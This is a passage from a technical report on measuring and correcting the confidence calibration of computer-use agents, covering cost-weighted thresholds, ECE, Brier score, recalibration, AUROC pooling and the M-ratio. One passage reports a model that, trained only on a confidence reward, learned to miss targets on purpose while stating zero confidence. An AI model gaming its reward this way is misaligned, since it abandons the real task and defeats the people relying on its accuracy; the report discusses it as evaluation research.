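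Errors differ even more. Suppose that, for the ten clicks, asking a question is half as bad as making an ordinary error and always leads to the right action. In one version, all four errors are ordinary. In the other, click 3 sends a payment to the wrong person, which is 50 times as bad as an ordinary error.

| Coverage | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost with ordinary errors | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 |
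| Total cost if click 3 is a payment | 5 | 4 | 52.5 | 52 | 53 |

Coverage of 80% is best when all the errors are ordinary, but when one of them is the payment, the harness should stop at 20%, because that error outweighs everything gained by carrying out more clicks. AURC is 0.239 in both versions because it counts errors regardless of their consequences.

To include consequences in the curve, the evaluator can give each wrong click a cost L and replace the count of errors with their sum:

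weighted risk(t) = sum of L over wrong clicks carried out / clicks carried out

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) defines risk in this general way for systems that check scientific claims, where wrongly supporting a claim is worse than wrongly rejecting one. The evaluator should set the error weights before seeing the results and try several values, because a factor of 50 is a judgment. The Clopper–Pearson bound does not apply to weighted risk, since it works only for yes-or-no errors.

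A single threshold works poorly when costs vary this much. If the harness required 99% confidence for payments and 60% for everything else, it would carry out seven of the ten clicks, making one ordinary error, and ask about the other three. The total cost would be 2.5, lower than with any single threshold.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give a rule for setting such thresholds, developed for text questions. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs L, and declining a question that has an answer costs C. If p is the probability of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, and declining is worth −C. The model should therefore answer when

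p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

With C at 0.2, the agent needs at least 40% confidence to set a font, where an error has a penalty of 1, and at least 98.8% to send a payment, where an error has a penalty of 99. The rule needs accurate probabilities, not just a good ranking, so an agent that is right only 90% of the time when it reports 99% confidence would send far too many wrong payments.

In these tests, the more skilled model was sometimes the worse one to rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, while Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62%. But GPT-5.6 Sol declined only 62% of the questions that a model should decline, while Gemini declined 92%. Gemini also scored higher on the cost-weighted measure, with 0.823 against 0.730. The cost-weighted scores depend on costs that came from language models comparing questions four at a time, with people checking a sample.

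A limit on harm also needs a clear denominator. *CORA* limits harmful actions carried out as a share of all proposed actions. This is Traub and colleagues' generalized risk, with harm in place of error. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the harness carries out 100, of which 40 are harmful, this rate is 4%, although 40% of the actions carried out were harmful. The guarantee also holds only on average, and in one of Feng and colleagues' tests the rate was 5.67%, above the limit of 5%.

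An agent can stay within a limit on harm even when many of the last actions it allows are harmful. On 1,075 steps, loosening *CORA*'s threshold from 0.5 to the calibrated value of 0.952 raised coverage from 85.8% to 90.0% and the rate of harm from 0.56% to 2.42%. The rate stayed below the 5% limit, but about 20 of the roughly 45 additional steps were harmful. An evaluator should measure how much coverage and harm increase each time the threshold is loosened, as well as the totals.

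Applying any of these weights requires the harness to identify what kind of action the agent is about to take. In the warehouse program, an agent that can't tell whether the arrow icon archives an order or receives stock can't judge how serious a mistake would be. A list of dangerous words such as "pay" and "delete" wouldn't catch an unlabeled icon. The harness should use the threshold for the worst plausible consequence of such a control until a tooltip or a person establishes what it does.

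## Checking whether stated probabilities are accurate

A rule such as sending a payment only when the agent is at least 98.8% confident works only if the agent's probabilities are accurate, and a good AUROC doesn't show that they are.

### Overconfidence and the reliability diagram

The simplest check is to compute overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. For the ten clicks in the AUROC example, mean confidence is 0.71 and accuracy is 0.60, so the agent is overconfident by 0.11.

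Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this difference. The imaginary agent B from the start of the report gave 90% to its 70 right actions and 40% to its 30 wrong ones. Its mean confidence was 75% and its accuracy was 70%, so it was overconfident by only five points, even though its 90% should have been 100% and its 40% should have been 0%.

Evaluators therefore sort the clicks into groups with similar confidence, called bins, and compare confidence with accuracy in each. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident agent's lie below it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, note that the diagram doesn't show how many items are in each bin, so an evaluator should print the counts next to it. With the ten clicks in two bins split at 0.70,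 the diagram has two points:

| Confidence | Clicks | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 or higher | 6 | 0.825 | 0.667 | 0.158 |
| Below 0.70 | 4 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.038 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, ignoring its direction and weighting each bin by its share of the clicks:

ECE = Σ (clicks in bin / all clicks) × |accuracy of bin − mean confidence of bin|

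The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.158 + 0.4 × 0.038 = 0.11. This equals the agent's overall overconfidence because the agent is overconfident in both bins. Agent B, which is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, has an ECE of 0.19.

An agent can get a perfect ECE without being able to tell its right clicks from its wrong ones. Agent A did so by stating 90% every time and being right 90 times out of 100. Similarly, the agent in the ten-click example was right six times, so if it had stated 60% for every click, its overconfidence and ECE would both have been zero. An ECE therefore means little without an AUROC.

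### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score, which Sumyk and Kosovan used for model judges, combines calibration and discrimination in one number. For a confidence c and an outcome y, which is 1 for a right click and 0 for a wrong one, the formula is

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The ten clicks have a Brier score of 0.202, and more than a third of that comes from the wrong click for which the agent stated a probability of 0.85. Stating 60% every time would score 0.24, which is worse. The Brier score also rewards an agent for stating the probability it believes. If a click has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while stating 90% gives 0.33.

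When an agent uses only a few confidence values, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each confidence value and the accuracy of the clicks that received it. Despite the name, lower reliability is better. Resolution is the average squared difference between those accuracies and the overall accuracy, so it is high if the agent's confidence separates right clicks from wrong ones. Uncertainty is a × (1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, so it doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

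The table applies this to two versions of the ten clicks. In the first, the agent states 60% for every click. In the second, it states 90% for the first eight and 50% for the last two. The table also includes agents A and B.

| | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten clicks, always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Ten clicks, 90% or 50% | 0.22 | 0.068 | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.218 |
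| Agent A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Agent B | 0.19 | 0.055 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.055 |

Agent A has a much better Brier score than either version of the ten clicks only because it makes fewer errors. To compare agents of different skill, an evaluator can calculate 1 − Brier score / uncertainty, which is the improvement over always stating the average accuracy. This value is 0 for agent A, 0.16 for the original ten clicks and 0.74 for agent B. A negative value means the agent would have scored better by always stating its average accuracy.

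### The effect of bins and sample size

ECE depends on the number of bins. For the ten clicks, it is 0.11 with one or two bins, 0.29 with five bins of two clicks, and 0.38 with one click per bin. With very few bins, overconfidence on some clicks cancels out underconfidence on others in the same bin, while with many bins, each has so few clicks that its accuracy differs from the agent's confidence by chance.

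Chance alone can produce a sizable ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent uses ten confidence levels, from 50% to 95% in steps of five points, equally often. Its true ECE is zero, but with ten bins an evaluator would measure about 0.10 on average from 100 clicks, 0.03 from 1,000 and 0.01 from 10,000. If the evaluator tested 1,000 clicks in familiar software and only 100 in novel software, the agent would look worse calibrated in the novel software. A fair comparison requires the same number of clicks and the same bins for both.

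The evaluator can compute an interval for ECE with the same bootstrap used for AUROC, which resamples whole programs. But each resample adds chance variation, so the resampled ECEs tend to be too high. The evaluator should therefore also simulate a perfectly calibrated agent by keeping the confidence scores and drawing each result at random, with the stated confidence as the probability of success. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how high ECE can get by chance alone. Overconfidence is the difference between two averages, so chance variation does not push it upward, and its interval is the easiest to interpret.

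A conclusion can also depend on which version of the measure is used, so it is worth checking several. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) repeats its analysis of image classifiers with several variants of ECE, with the Brier score, and with reliability diagrams.

### HyperClick

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, measured calibration on ScreenSpot-Pro for several general models and models specialized in operating software. They measured confidence in two ways, from the probabilities of the coordinate tokens and from a number between 0 and 1 that the model stated. Both were higher than the models' accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.481 for UI-TARS-1.5, 0.589 for UI-TARS-7B and 0.631 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 items, as Li and colleagues report, so chance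 can't explain values this high.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 26.8% of the items right. If it was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 90%. Current models have much less room to be overconfident. GPT-6 Astra got 92.7% right on this test set, so its mean confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most about seven points. The gap could be larger in software where it is less accurate.

The team then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to state a confidence with each click, and called the result HyperClick. The training rewarded the model for hitting the target and for giving a confidence close to a set value. HyperClick-7B's ECE was 0.249, a large improvement, but its accuracy also rose, to 48.2%. If Qwen's mean confidence had stayed at 90%, this rise alone would have lowered ECE to about 0.42, so more than half of the improvement may be due to more accurate clicks.

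HyperClick learned to state a value that reflects how close a click is to the center of the target box, which isn't quite the probability of being right. The value is 1 at the center, about 0.14 at the middle of an edge, where a click still counts as right, and zero outside the box. The team says the value is not meant as an absolute probability, so ECE is a slightly odd way to judge it. They also tried a version in which every right click had a value of 1. That version's reward amounts to the Brier score, so it favors stating the true probability. They preferred the version based on closeness to the center because it was more accurate on ScreenSpot-v2 (93.7% compared with 92.7%).

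Training for calibration alone can produce a useless model. In one experiment, a model trained with only the confidence reward learned to miss on purpose and state zero confidence. It was almost perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 fell to 2.1%.

HyperClick's stated confidence also varies when it is asked about the same click repeatedly. Across eight answers at a temperature of 1, the variance averaged 0.019 for the 7B model, which the team considers stable. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so a single answer of 80% is fairly imprecise.

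### Recalibration

If an agent's scores are consistently too high, an evaluator can correct them without retraining the agent. This is called recalibration, and it requires labeled clicks that the evaluator doesn't reuse for testing.

Temperature scaling uses a single number, T, which has nothing to do with the randomness setting of the same name except that both divide the model's raw scores. For a single confidence c, the formula is

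new confidence = 1 / (1 + ((1 − c) / c)^(1/T))

With T = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%, 90% becomes 75% and 60% becomes 55%. The evaluator picks the T that makes the observed results most probable. In this form, the method can't bring a score from above 50% to below it, however large T is, so it could not correct an agent that states 90% and is right 27% of the time. Platt scaling could correct such an agent because it adds a second number that shifts all the scores up or down.

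Isotonic regression instead fits a series of steps that never go down as confidence rises. For the ten clicks, it would replace the two lowest scores with 0%, the next six with 67% and the top two with 100%. ECE on these clicks would then be zero, but the 100% is based on only two clicks. Isotonic regression can correct more kinds of error than temperature scaling, but it needs more data to do so reliably.

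Guo and colleagues compared methods for correcting stated probabilities on image and text classifiers. For one image classifier, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression lowered it to 5.0%. The most flexible method they tried, which fits thousands of parameters, raised it to 25.5%. An evaluator with a few hundred labeled clicks should probably start with a method that fits only one or two parameters.

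Recalibration adds no information about a click. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling of a single score keep the clicks in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can merge scores into ties, which may change AUROC somewhat.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) gives an example of this limit. The study used puzzle pieces rather than screens, but the problem resembles choosing between similar icons. A person described one of 24 pieces, and GPT-4.1 had to identify and place it. It chose the correct piece in 53.4% of 554 placements. The study compared the probability of the token naming the piece, the same probability after temperature scaling (T = 16.5), and a probability that the model stated in a separate call. The last row of the table shows the score for always stating the average accuracy.

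| Confidence | Mean | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.973 | 0.442 | 0.439 | 0.644 |
| Token probability, rescaled | 0.531 | 0.157 | 0.271 | 0.623 |
| Stated probability | 0.547 | 0.152 | 0.253 | 0.648 |
| Always 53.4% | 0.534 | 0 | 0.249 | 0.500 |

Rescaling removed the overconfidence and cut the ECE by about two thirds, but the model was no better at telling right placements from wrong ones. AUROC changed slightly because the team rescaled the probabilities of all 24 pieces together, which can change how placements rank by probability. Neither of the better-calibrated confidence scores had a better Brier score than always stating the average.

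The team also tested whether such a confidence score helps people. One group of 42 participants saw a precise description of each piece the model had chosen. They accepted 57% of the wrong placements and 79% of the right ones. Another group saw the same descriptions, but with an expression of doubt added wherever the model's stated probabilities were widely spread. They accepted 50% of the wrong placements but only 60% of the right ones. When the researchers added doubt only to placements they knew were wrong, participants accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the right ones. In this experiment, the spread of the model's probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.5, so it was no better than guessing at identifying wrong placements. The differences between the first two groups could be due to chance, but they give no sign that people benefit from doubt that is unrelated to the errors.

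### Does a recalibration carry over to novel software?

All of these corrections assume that new clicks resemble the ones used for fitting. The evaluator checks this with a transfer test, fitting the recalibration on some familiar programs, freezing it, and then measuring ECE and overconfidence on other familiar programs and on novel ones. Results on the other familiar programs show how well the recalibration works when only the program changes. Any further increase in ECE on the novel programs is associated with their novelty.

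The example of the 80% threshold shows how recalibration can fail if the evaluator replaces each score with the accuracy of its group in the familiar software. The agent made many more errors in the novel software, although its AUROC was 0.85 in both kinds.

| Original confidence | Recalibrated confidence | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or higher | 98% | 98% | 75% |
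| Below 80% | 59% | 59% | 8% |

ECE is zero on the familiar software and 0.38 on the novel software.

A poor result can mean that the scores only need a new scale, as here, or that they no longer predict errors. To find out which, the evaluator can fit a second recalibration on some of the novel programs and test it on the rest. If ECE falls and AUROC is good, a modest number of labels from novel software is enough to correct the scores. The puzzle study suggests a case where the original scale would fail. The models that Poelitz and colleagues tested made many more errors when a board had several look-alike pieces, but they were hardly less sure of their choices.

 

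In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) ran transfer tests with agents that answer questions by writing code and using tools, again without screens. They calculated 48 features from the token probabilities of each run, such as how confidence changed between steps and how steady it was in the last step. A simple statistical model, the calibrator, used these features to estimate the probability that the run had succeeded. The table compares calibrators trained on another set of questions with calibrators trained on the target set.

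| Trained on | Tested on | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained directly | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

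The calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, ranked runs on HLE, a set of very hard questions, just as well as a calibrator trained on HLE did, but its probabilities were off by 50 percentage points on average. The team attributes this error to different patterns of reasoning in the two sets. A much lower success rate on HLE could also cause it, as in the example of the 80% threshold. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the ranking got worse too, so just rescaling the probabilities would not have fixed the problem.

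It was hard to predict which transfers would work. The recalibration failed to transfer to HLE, which the team had classed as similar to MMLU-Pro, but it did transfer to StrategyQA, which they had classed as different. An evaluator should therefore test the recalibration on a new program, even one that seems similar to the familiar ones. Small differences in the table mean little, because the model that judged whether runs succeeded agreed with human experts only 90% to 95% of the time.

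Training on more varied tasks reduced calibration error. A calibrator trained on seven sets of questions had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools, compared with 0.142 for one trained on GAIA itself and about 0.26 for calibrators transferred from a single domain. The calibrator trained on GAIA still had the better AUROC, 0.686 compared with 0.647. For computer use, this is a reason to fit a recalibration on many different programs, including some novel ones, and to test it on other novel programs.

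## Separating self-knowledge from skill across familiar and novel software

Agents tend to make more mistakes in unfamiliar software, which alone can make their self-knowledge look worse. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on the same tasks in different apps, such as setting an alarm in several clock apps. Eleven agents completed 38.7% of tasks in apps from the established AndroidWorld benchmark, but only 27.3% in newly added apps. The study didn't measure confidence. If the agents had been equally confident in both groups of apps, their overconfidence would have been 11.4 percentage points higher in the new ones, even if they were just as good at telling their right actions from their wrong ones.

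A higher calibration error in novel software therefore doesn't show that an agent is worse at noticing its mistakes there. AUROC, the chance that a correct click has higher confidence than an incorrect one, doesn't automatically change with accuracy. But it can be misleading when an evaluator combines results from different programs.

### Pooling familiar and novel programs

Suppose an agent makes 100 clicks in a familiar program and 100 in a novel one. In the familiar program, it gets 90 right and gives every click 90% confidence. In the novel program, it gets 30 right and gives every click 50% confidence. Within each program, right and wrong clicks have the same confidence, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. If the evaluator pools the two programs, there are 120 right clicks and 80 wrong ones, which make 9,600 pairs of one right click and one wrong one.

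| Right click from | Wrong click from | Pairs | Which has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar program | Novel program | 6,300 | The right click |
| Novel program | Familiar program | 300 | The wrong click |
| Familiar program | Familiar program | 900 | Tie |
| Novel program | Novel program | 2,100 | Tie |

With ties counted as half, the pooled AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600, or 0.81.

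The pooled figure shows that the agent is less confident in unfamiliar software, so a harness that asked about every click below 60% confidence would prevent 70 of the 80 errors. The separate figures show that the agent can't recognize individual mistakes within a program. Its confidence therefore wouldn't help someone who used it only in the novel program decide which clicks to check. Evaluators should report both the pooled and separate figures, since neither can be worked out from the other.

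*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) writes the pooled figure as a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both clicks come from the same group. In the example it is 3,000 / 9,600, or 31%, and the AUROC between the two programs is 0.95. With 50 similar programs instead of two, λ would be about 2%, so the pooled AUROC would measure almost nothing about how well the agent recognizes individual mistakes within a program.

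Real results show the same pattern. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested language models that answered each question several times. One confidence score had an AUROC of 0.801 for telling right from wrong answers to different questions, but 0.583 for answers to the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799 because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, found a similar gap for an agent that does household tasks in a text-only world. Over the first three steps, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.825 for telling easier tasks from harder ones and 0.606 for telling successful from failed attempts at the same task. Training the agent to state its confidence more accurately improved the pooled AUROC but did not clearly improve the same-task AUROC.

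Pooling can even reverse a comparison. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) compared 35 confidence methods on four sets of questions and found pairs in which one method was better on every set but worse on some mixtures of them. Two evaluators who tested the same agents with different proportions of novel software could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

### PACE

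Li and colleagues' study of click confidence includes a case where calibration and AUROC point in opposite directions. They call their weighted digit entropy place-aware coordinate entropy (PACE):

PACE = −Σ vₖHₖ / Σ vₖ

Hₖ is the entropy of digit k, and vₖ is its place value, which is 100, 10 or 1 for a three-digit coordinate, so the hundreds digit gets about 90% of the weight. Because of the minus sign, a higher score means more confidence.

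In the earlier example of two similar warehouse icons, the weights raise the average entropy from 0.23 to 0.62 when the agent is unsure which icon to click, and lower it from 0.77 to 0.02 when the agent is unsure only where on the icon to click. Uncertainty is now higher for the click that risks selecting the wrong icon.

The team tested eight open agents on ScreenSpot-v2 and ScreenSpot-Pro. They also compared PACE with 12 other scores on three of the agents. The table shows AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro for the best score in each family. The scores in the last two rows use only the coordinate digits.

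| Score | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model (best of 3) | 0.547 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| Tokens of the whole response (best of 3) | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Ten repeated clicks (best of 2) | 0.724 | 0.683 | 0.810 |
| Digit entropy, equal weights | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

PACE did best for all three agents and needed no extra calls to the model. The other three digit-only baselines did worse than digit entropy with equal weights. For EvoCUA-8B and UGround-V1-7B, most of the gain came from ignoring everything in the response except the digits. The place-value weights added between 0.010 and 0.031, and for EvoCUA-8B chance could explain the difference. The exact weights made little difference, since using only the hundreds digit gave an average AUROC of 0.847, compared with 0.851 for PACE.

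The weights help more when a harness carries out only the most confident clicks. At 5% coverage on ScreenSpot-Pro, five agents averaged 73.2% accuracy with PACE and 63.8% with equal weights. At 50% coverage, they averaged 59.1% and 57.8%.

The weights don't suit every coordinate format. For a model that gives pixel positions at varying resolutions, they made AUROC slightly worse. On a phone screen 2,100 pixels high, the thousands digit barely varied, and leaving it out raised the gain over equal weights from 0.020 to 0.061.

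MAI-UI-8B's results on the two test sets look contradictory:

| | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Mean token confidence | 95.2% | 93.9% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0.7 points | 44.5 points |
| AUROC of PACE | 0.596 | 0.790 |

MAI-UI-8B has a much larger gap between confidence and accuracy on professional software, yet its AUROC is higher there. It is an extreme case, but PACE had a higher AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro for all eight agents, by 0.023 to 0.194.

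Mean token confidence covers the whole response, while PACE covers only the coordinate digits. The two measures also cover different clicks, because PACE's main analysis includes a click only if both coordinates have three digits. On a scale from 0 to 999, that would leave out clicks near the top and left edges of the screen, where many menus and toolbars are. The study also reports that a perfect ranking of MAI-UI-8B's clicks would score 0.912 when accuracy is averaged over all levels of coverage. This implies that about 61% of the included clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro were right, rather than 49.4%.

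The higher AUROC also does not show that agents have better self-knowledge in professional software. ScreenSpot-Pro pools 23 applications, so an agent can get a good AUROC just by being less confident in the harder ones. MAI-UI-8B made only about 70 errors on ScreenSpot-v2, so its AUROC there has a margin of error of at least ±0.06. Some of those errors may also be valid clicks on equivalent controls.

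Professional software is only a proxy for novel software. ScreenSpot-Pro includes Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB, which people have written manuals and forum posts about for decades. Its targets are also small, which would make them hard to hit in any program.

### Adjusting for skill with the M-ratio

Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. People who are better at a task have better evidence for each answer, so their confidence is usually more informative. Psychologists have a standard way to adjust for this in tasks with two possible answers.

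Suppose an evaluator marks icons in many programs, half of which archive something and half of which receive stock, and asks the agent which kind each one is. The agent's skill is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of "archive" icons that the agent labels "archive", and the false-alarm rate is the share of "receive" icons that it labels "archive". The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. An agent with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% therefore has a d′ of about 2.

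Signal detection theory, which underlies this, treats the agent's evidence about each icon as a number drawn from one of two bell curves whose centers are d′ apart. The agent's answer depends on which side of a dividing line the number falls, and an ideal agent is more confident the further the number is from the line. With the line halfway between the centers, an ideal agent has an AUROC of about 0.80 when d′ is 2 (84% right) and about 0.66 when d′ is 1 (69% right). Even an agent that used its evidence perfectly would therefore have a lower AUROC in software where it was less skilled.

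Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal agent would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the M-ratio is 0.7, so the agent's confidence reflects only part of the evidence behind its answers.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a sentence was missing a "the". M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC mostly followed skill, correlating at 0.9 with d′. In one comparison, DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on positive and negative texts than Mistral had on speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio, so its AUROC was apparently higher because its task was easier for it.

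The M-ratio doesn't solve the pooling problem, because mixing easy and hard items can still make people look more self-aware. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 31 people judged which of two displays contained a patch with higher contrast. When the analysis included all the contrast levels instead of only the most common one, the average M-ratio rose by 0.178 and AUROC by 0.034, although d′ barely changed.

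The ratio is also unstable when d′ is small, since it divides by d′. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, ran a language model in two number formats, one more compressed than the other, on the same 3,000 questions. For questions about arts and literature, the M-ratio was 0.606 in one format and 1.542 in the other. Ranking four subjects by M-ratio gave unrelated orders in the two formats, while ranking them by AUROC gave the same order. An agent that is close to guessing in a novel program would have a low d′, so its M-ratio would be least reliable in the programs where the evaluator most wants to use it.

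The bigger obstacle is that the agent can click anywhere on the screen rather than choosing between two answers, so there are no hit and false-alarm rates from which to calculate d′. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives wouldn't solve this, because d′ and meta-d′ would then both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, and their ratio would be close to 1 regardless of what the agent knew about itself. The M-ratio is suitable for two-choice questions about an interface, such as whether a marked button is active, if the evaluator can ask enough of them. Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 items per task.

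### An information measure, and a finding that disappeared

For tasks without two fixed answers, Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses a measure from information theory:

normalized information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H(correctness) is an outsider's uncertainty about whether a given answer is right when they know only the overall accuracy. I(correctness; confidence) is how much of that uncertainty disappears, on average, when they also learn the agent's confidence. The ratio I/H is 0 if confidence gives no information about correctness and 1 if it fully determines correctness. In the pooling example, the ratio is 0 within each program but 0.30 for the two together, so it should be calculated separately for each program, as AUROC should.

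Normalized information doesn't completely remove the effect of skill either. In the earlier example of an 80% confidence threshold, the agent had an AUROC of 0.85 in both familiar and novel software. Its normalized information is 0.34 in the familiar software and 0.39 in the novel, only because the share of wrong clicks differs. Small samples also inflate the measure. With eight confidence levels and 100 clicks, chance alone produces about 0.05 bits of apparent information. Cacioli estimates this amount by shuffling the confidence scores 2,000 times, then subtracts it.

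In Cacioli's study, four small open language models answered 8,000 trivia and search questions at seven temperatures, for 224,000 answers in all. Confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer. The first two versions of the paper reported that, on the trivia questions, the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was.

The result came largely from a scoring fault. The grading software often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of the answers that people judged correct for one model and 26% for another. The third version corrects much of this, and the table shows the effect on the trivia questions.

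| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Information before | Information after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B (instruct) | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Mistral's confidence dropped from most informative to third. On the trivia questions, the rank correlation between accuracy and information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80, which means little with four models. On the search questions, it is now zero. Cacioli withdrew the claim. The paper still describes Gemma-2 as the least informative model on both sets of questions, but Mistral scored lower on the search questions (0.085 compared with 0.108).

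Confidence was still least informative on science and technology for all four models. The models with more informative confidence also still gained more accuracy when they declined to give the half of their answers they were least confident in. The gains ranged from 17.4 points for Gemma-2 to 26.3 for the base version of Llama-3. This link is almost inevitable, since both measures describe how well the same scores sort the same answers.

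The scoring fault matters for computer-use agents because it affected one model more than the others. A scorer that misreads one agent's coordinate format, or rejects long descriptions of what an icon does, would also score some agents less accurately than others. The human check of the labels should therefore cover each agent separately. Even after Cacioli's correction, 18.4% of the answers the scorer rejected in a further check were correct, and the rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

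### An analysis for familiar and novel software

No single number removes the effect of skill from free clicks, so an evaluator has to rely on the design of the comparison. The main result should be AUROC within programs, which uses only pairs of one correct and one incorrect click from the same program. Programs without errors therefore contribute no pairs. If an agent gets 90% of its clicks right and makes ten clicks per program, about a third of the programs will have no errors, so this analysis needs more clicks per program than a comparison of success rates does.

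The evaluator should then repeat the comparison on items matched for difficulty. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares language models' confidence on questions in African languages with their confidence on English questions that are about as hard. It measures difficulty partly by how well the other models in the study did on the same items. An evaluator of computer-use agents could similarly pair a familiar item that 60% of other agents get right with a novel item that 60% get right. The evaluator shouldn't use the tested agent's own results for matching, because the agent's confidence is supposed to predict those results.

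Giving agents the same task in different programs isn't enough to match difficulty. Tran and colleagues kept the goal fixed, and success still varied greatly from one new app to another. Difficulty estimates are also noisy when they come from only a few other agents. A familiar item may look as hard as a typical novel one only because those agents failed it by chance, and it will then be easier for the tested agent. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the tested agent's accuracy on the matched familiar and novel items.

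Matching items on difficulty can also remove some of the effect of novelty. If the other agents don't know the novel programs either, those items are hard partly because they are novel. The matched comparison shows whether an agent judges itself less accurately in novel software when the items are equally hard, but not the whole effect of novelty, so the unmatched results belong next to it.

Even within one program, an agent could get a good AUROC by noticing that some targets are tiny. To measure how much such cues contribute, the evaluator needs a baseline that predicts the agent's errors from the items alone. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, built one for factual questions. A tiny separate model read each question, and a classifier used that model's output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly.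 The classifier had no access to Llama, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

Much of the baseline classifier's performance came from learning which subjects Llama was weak in. On one dataset, its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58 when the team trained and tested it on different subjects. A classifier that used Llama's own activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70, so its lead over the baseline grew from 6 to 13 points. A classifier for a computer-use agent is likely to learn which programs the agent is weak in, in the same way.

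Seo and colleagues count the lead over the baseline as self-awareness. This is generous, because a larger outside model can do better, as Ashuach and colleagues' comparison suggests. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), too, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B predicted about equally well from a question whether either of them would answer it correctly. A strong baseline for clicks would therefore include a second vision model and simple features such as the target's size, whether it has a text label, and the number of controls on the screen. If adding the agent's confidence to these features improves predictions in programs that weren't used for training, the confidence contains information that the features don't.

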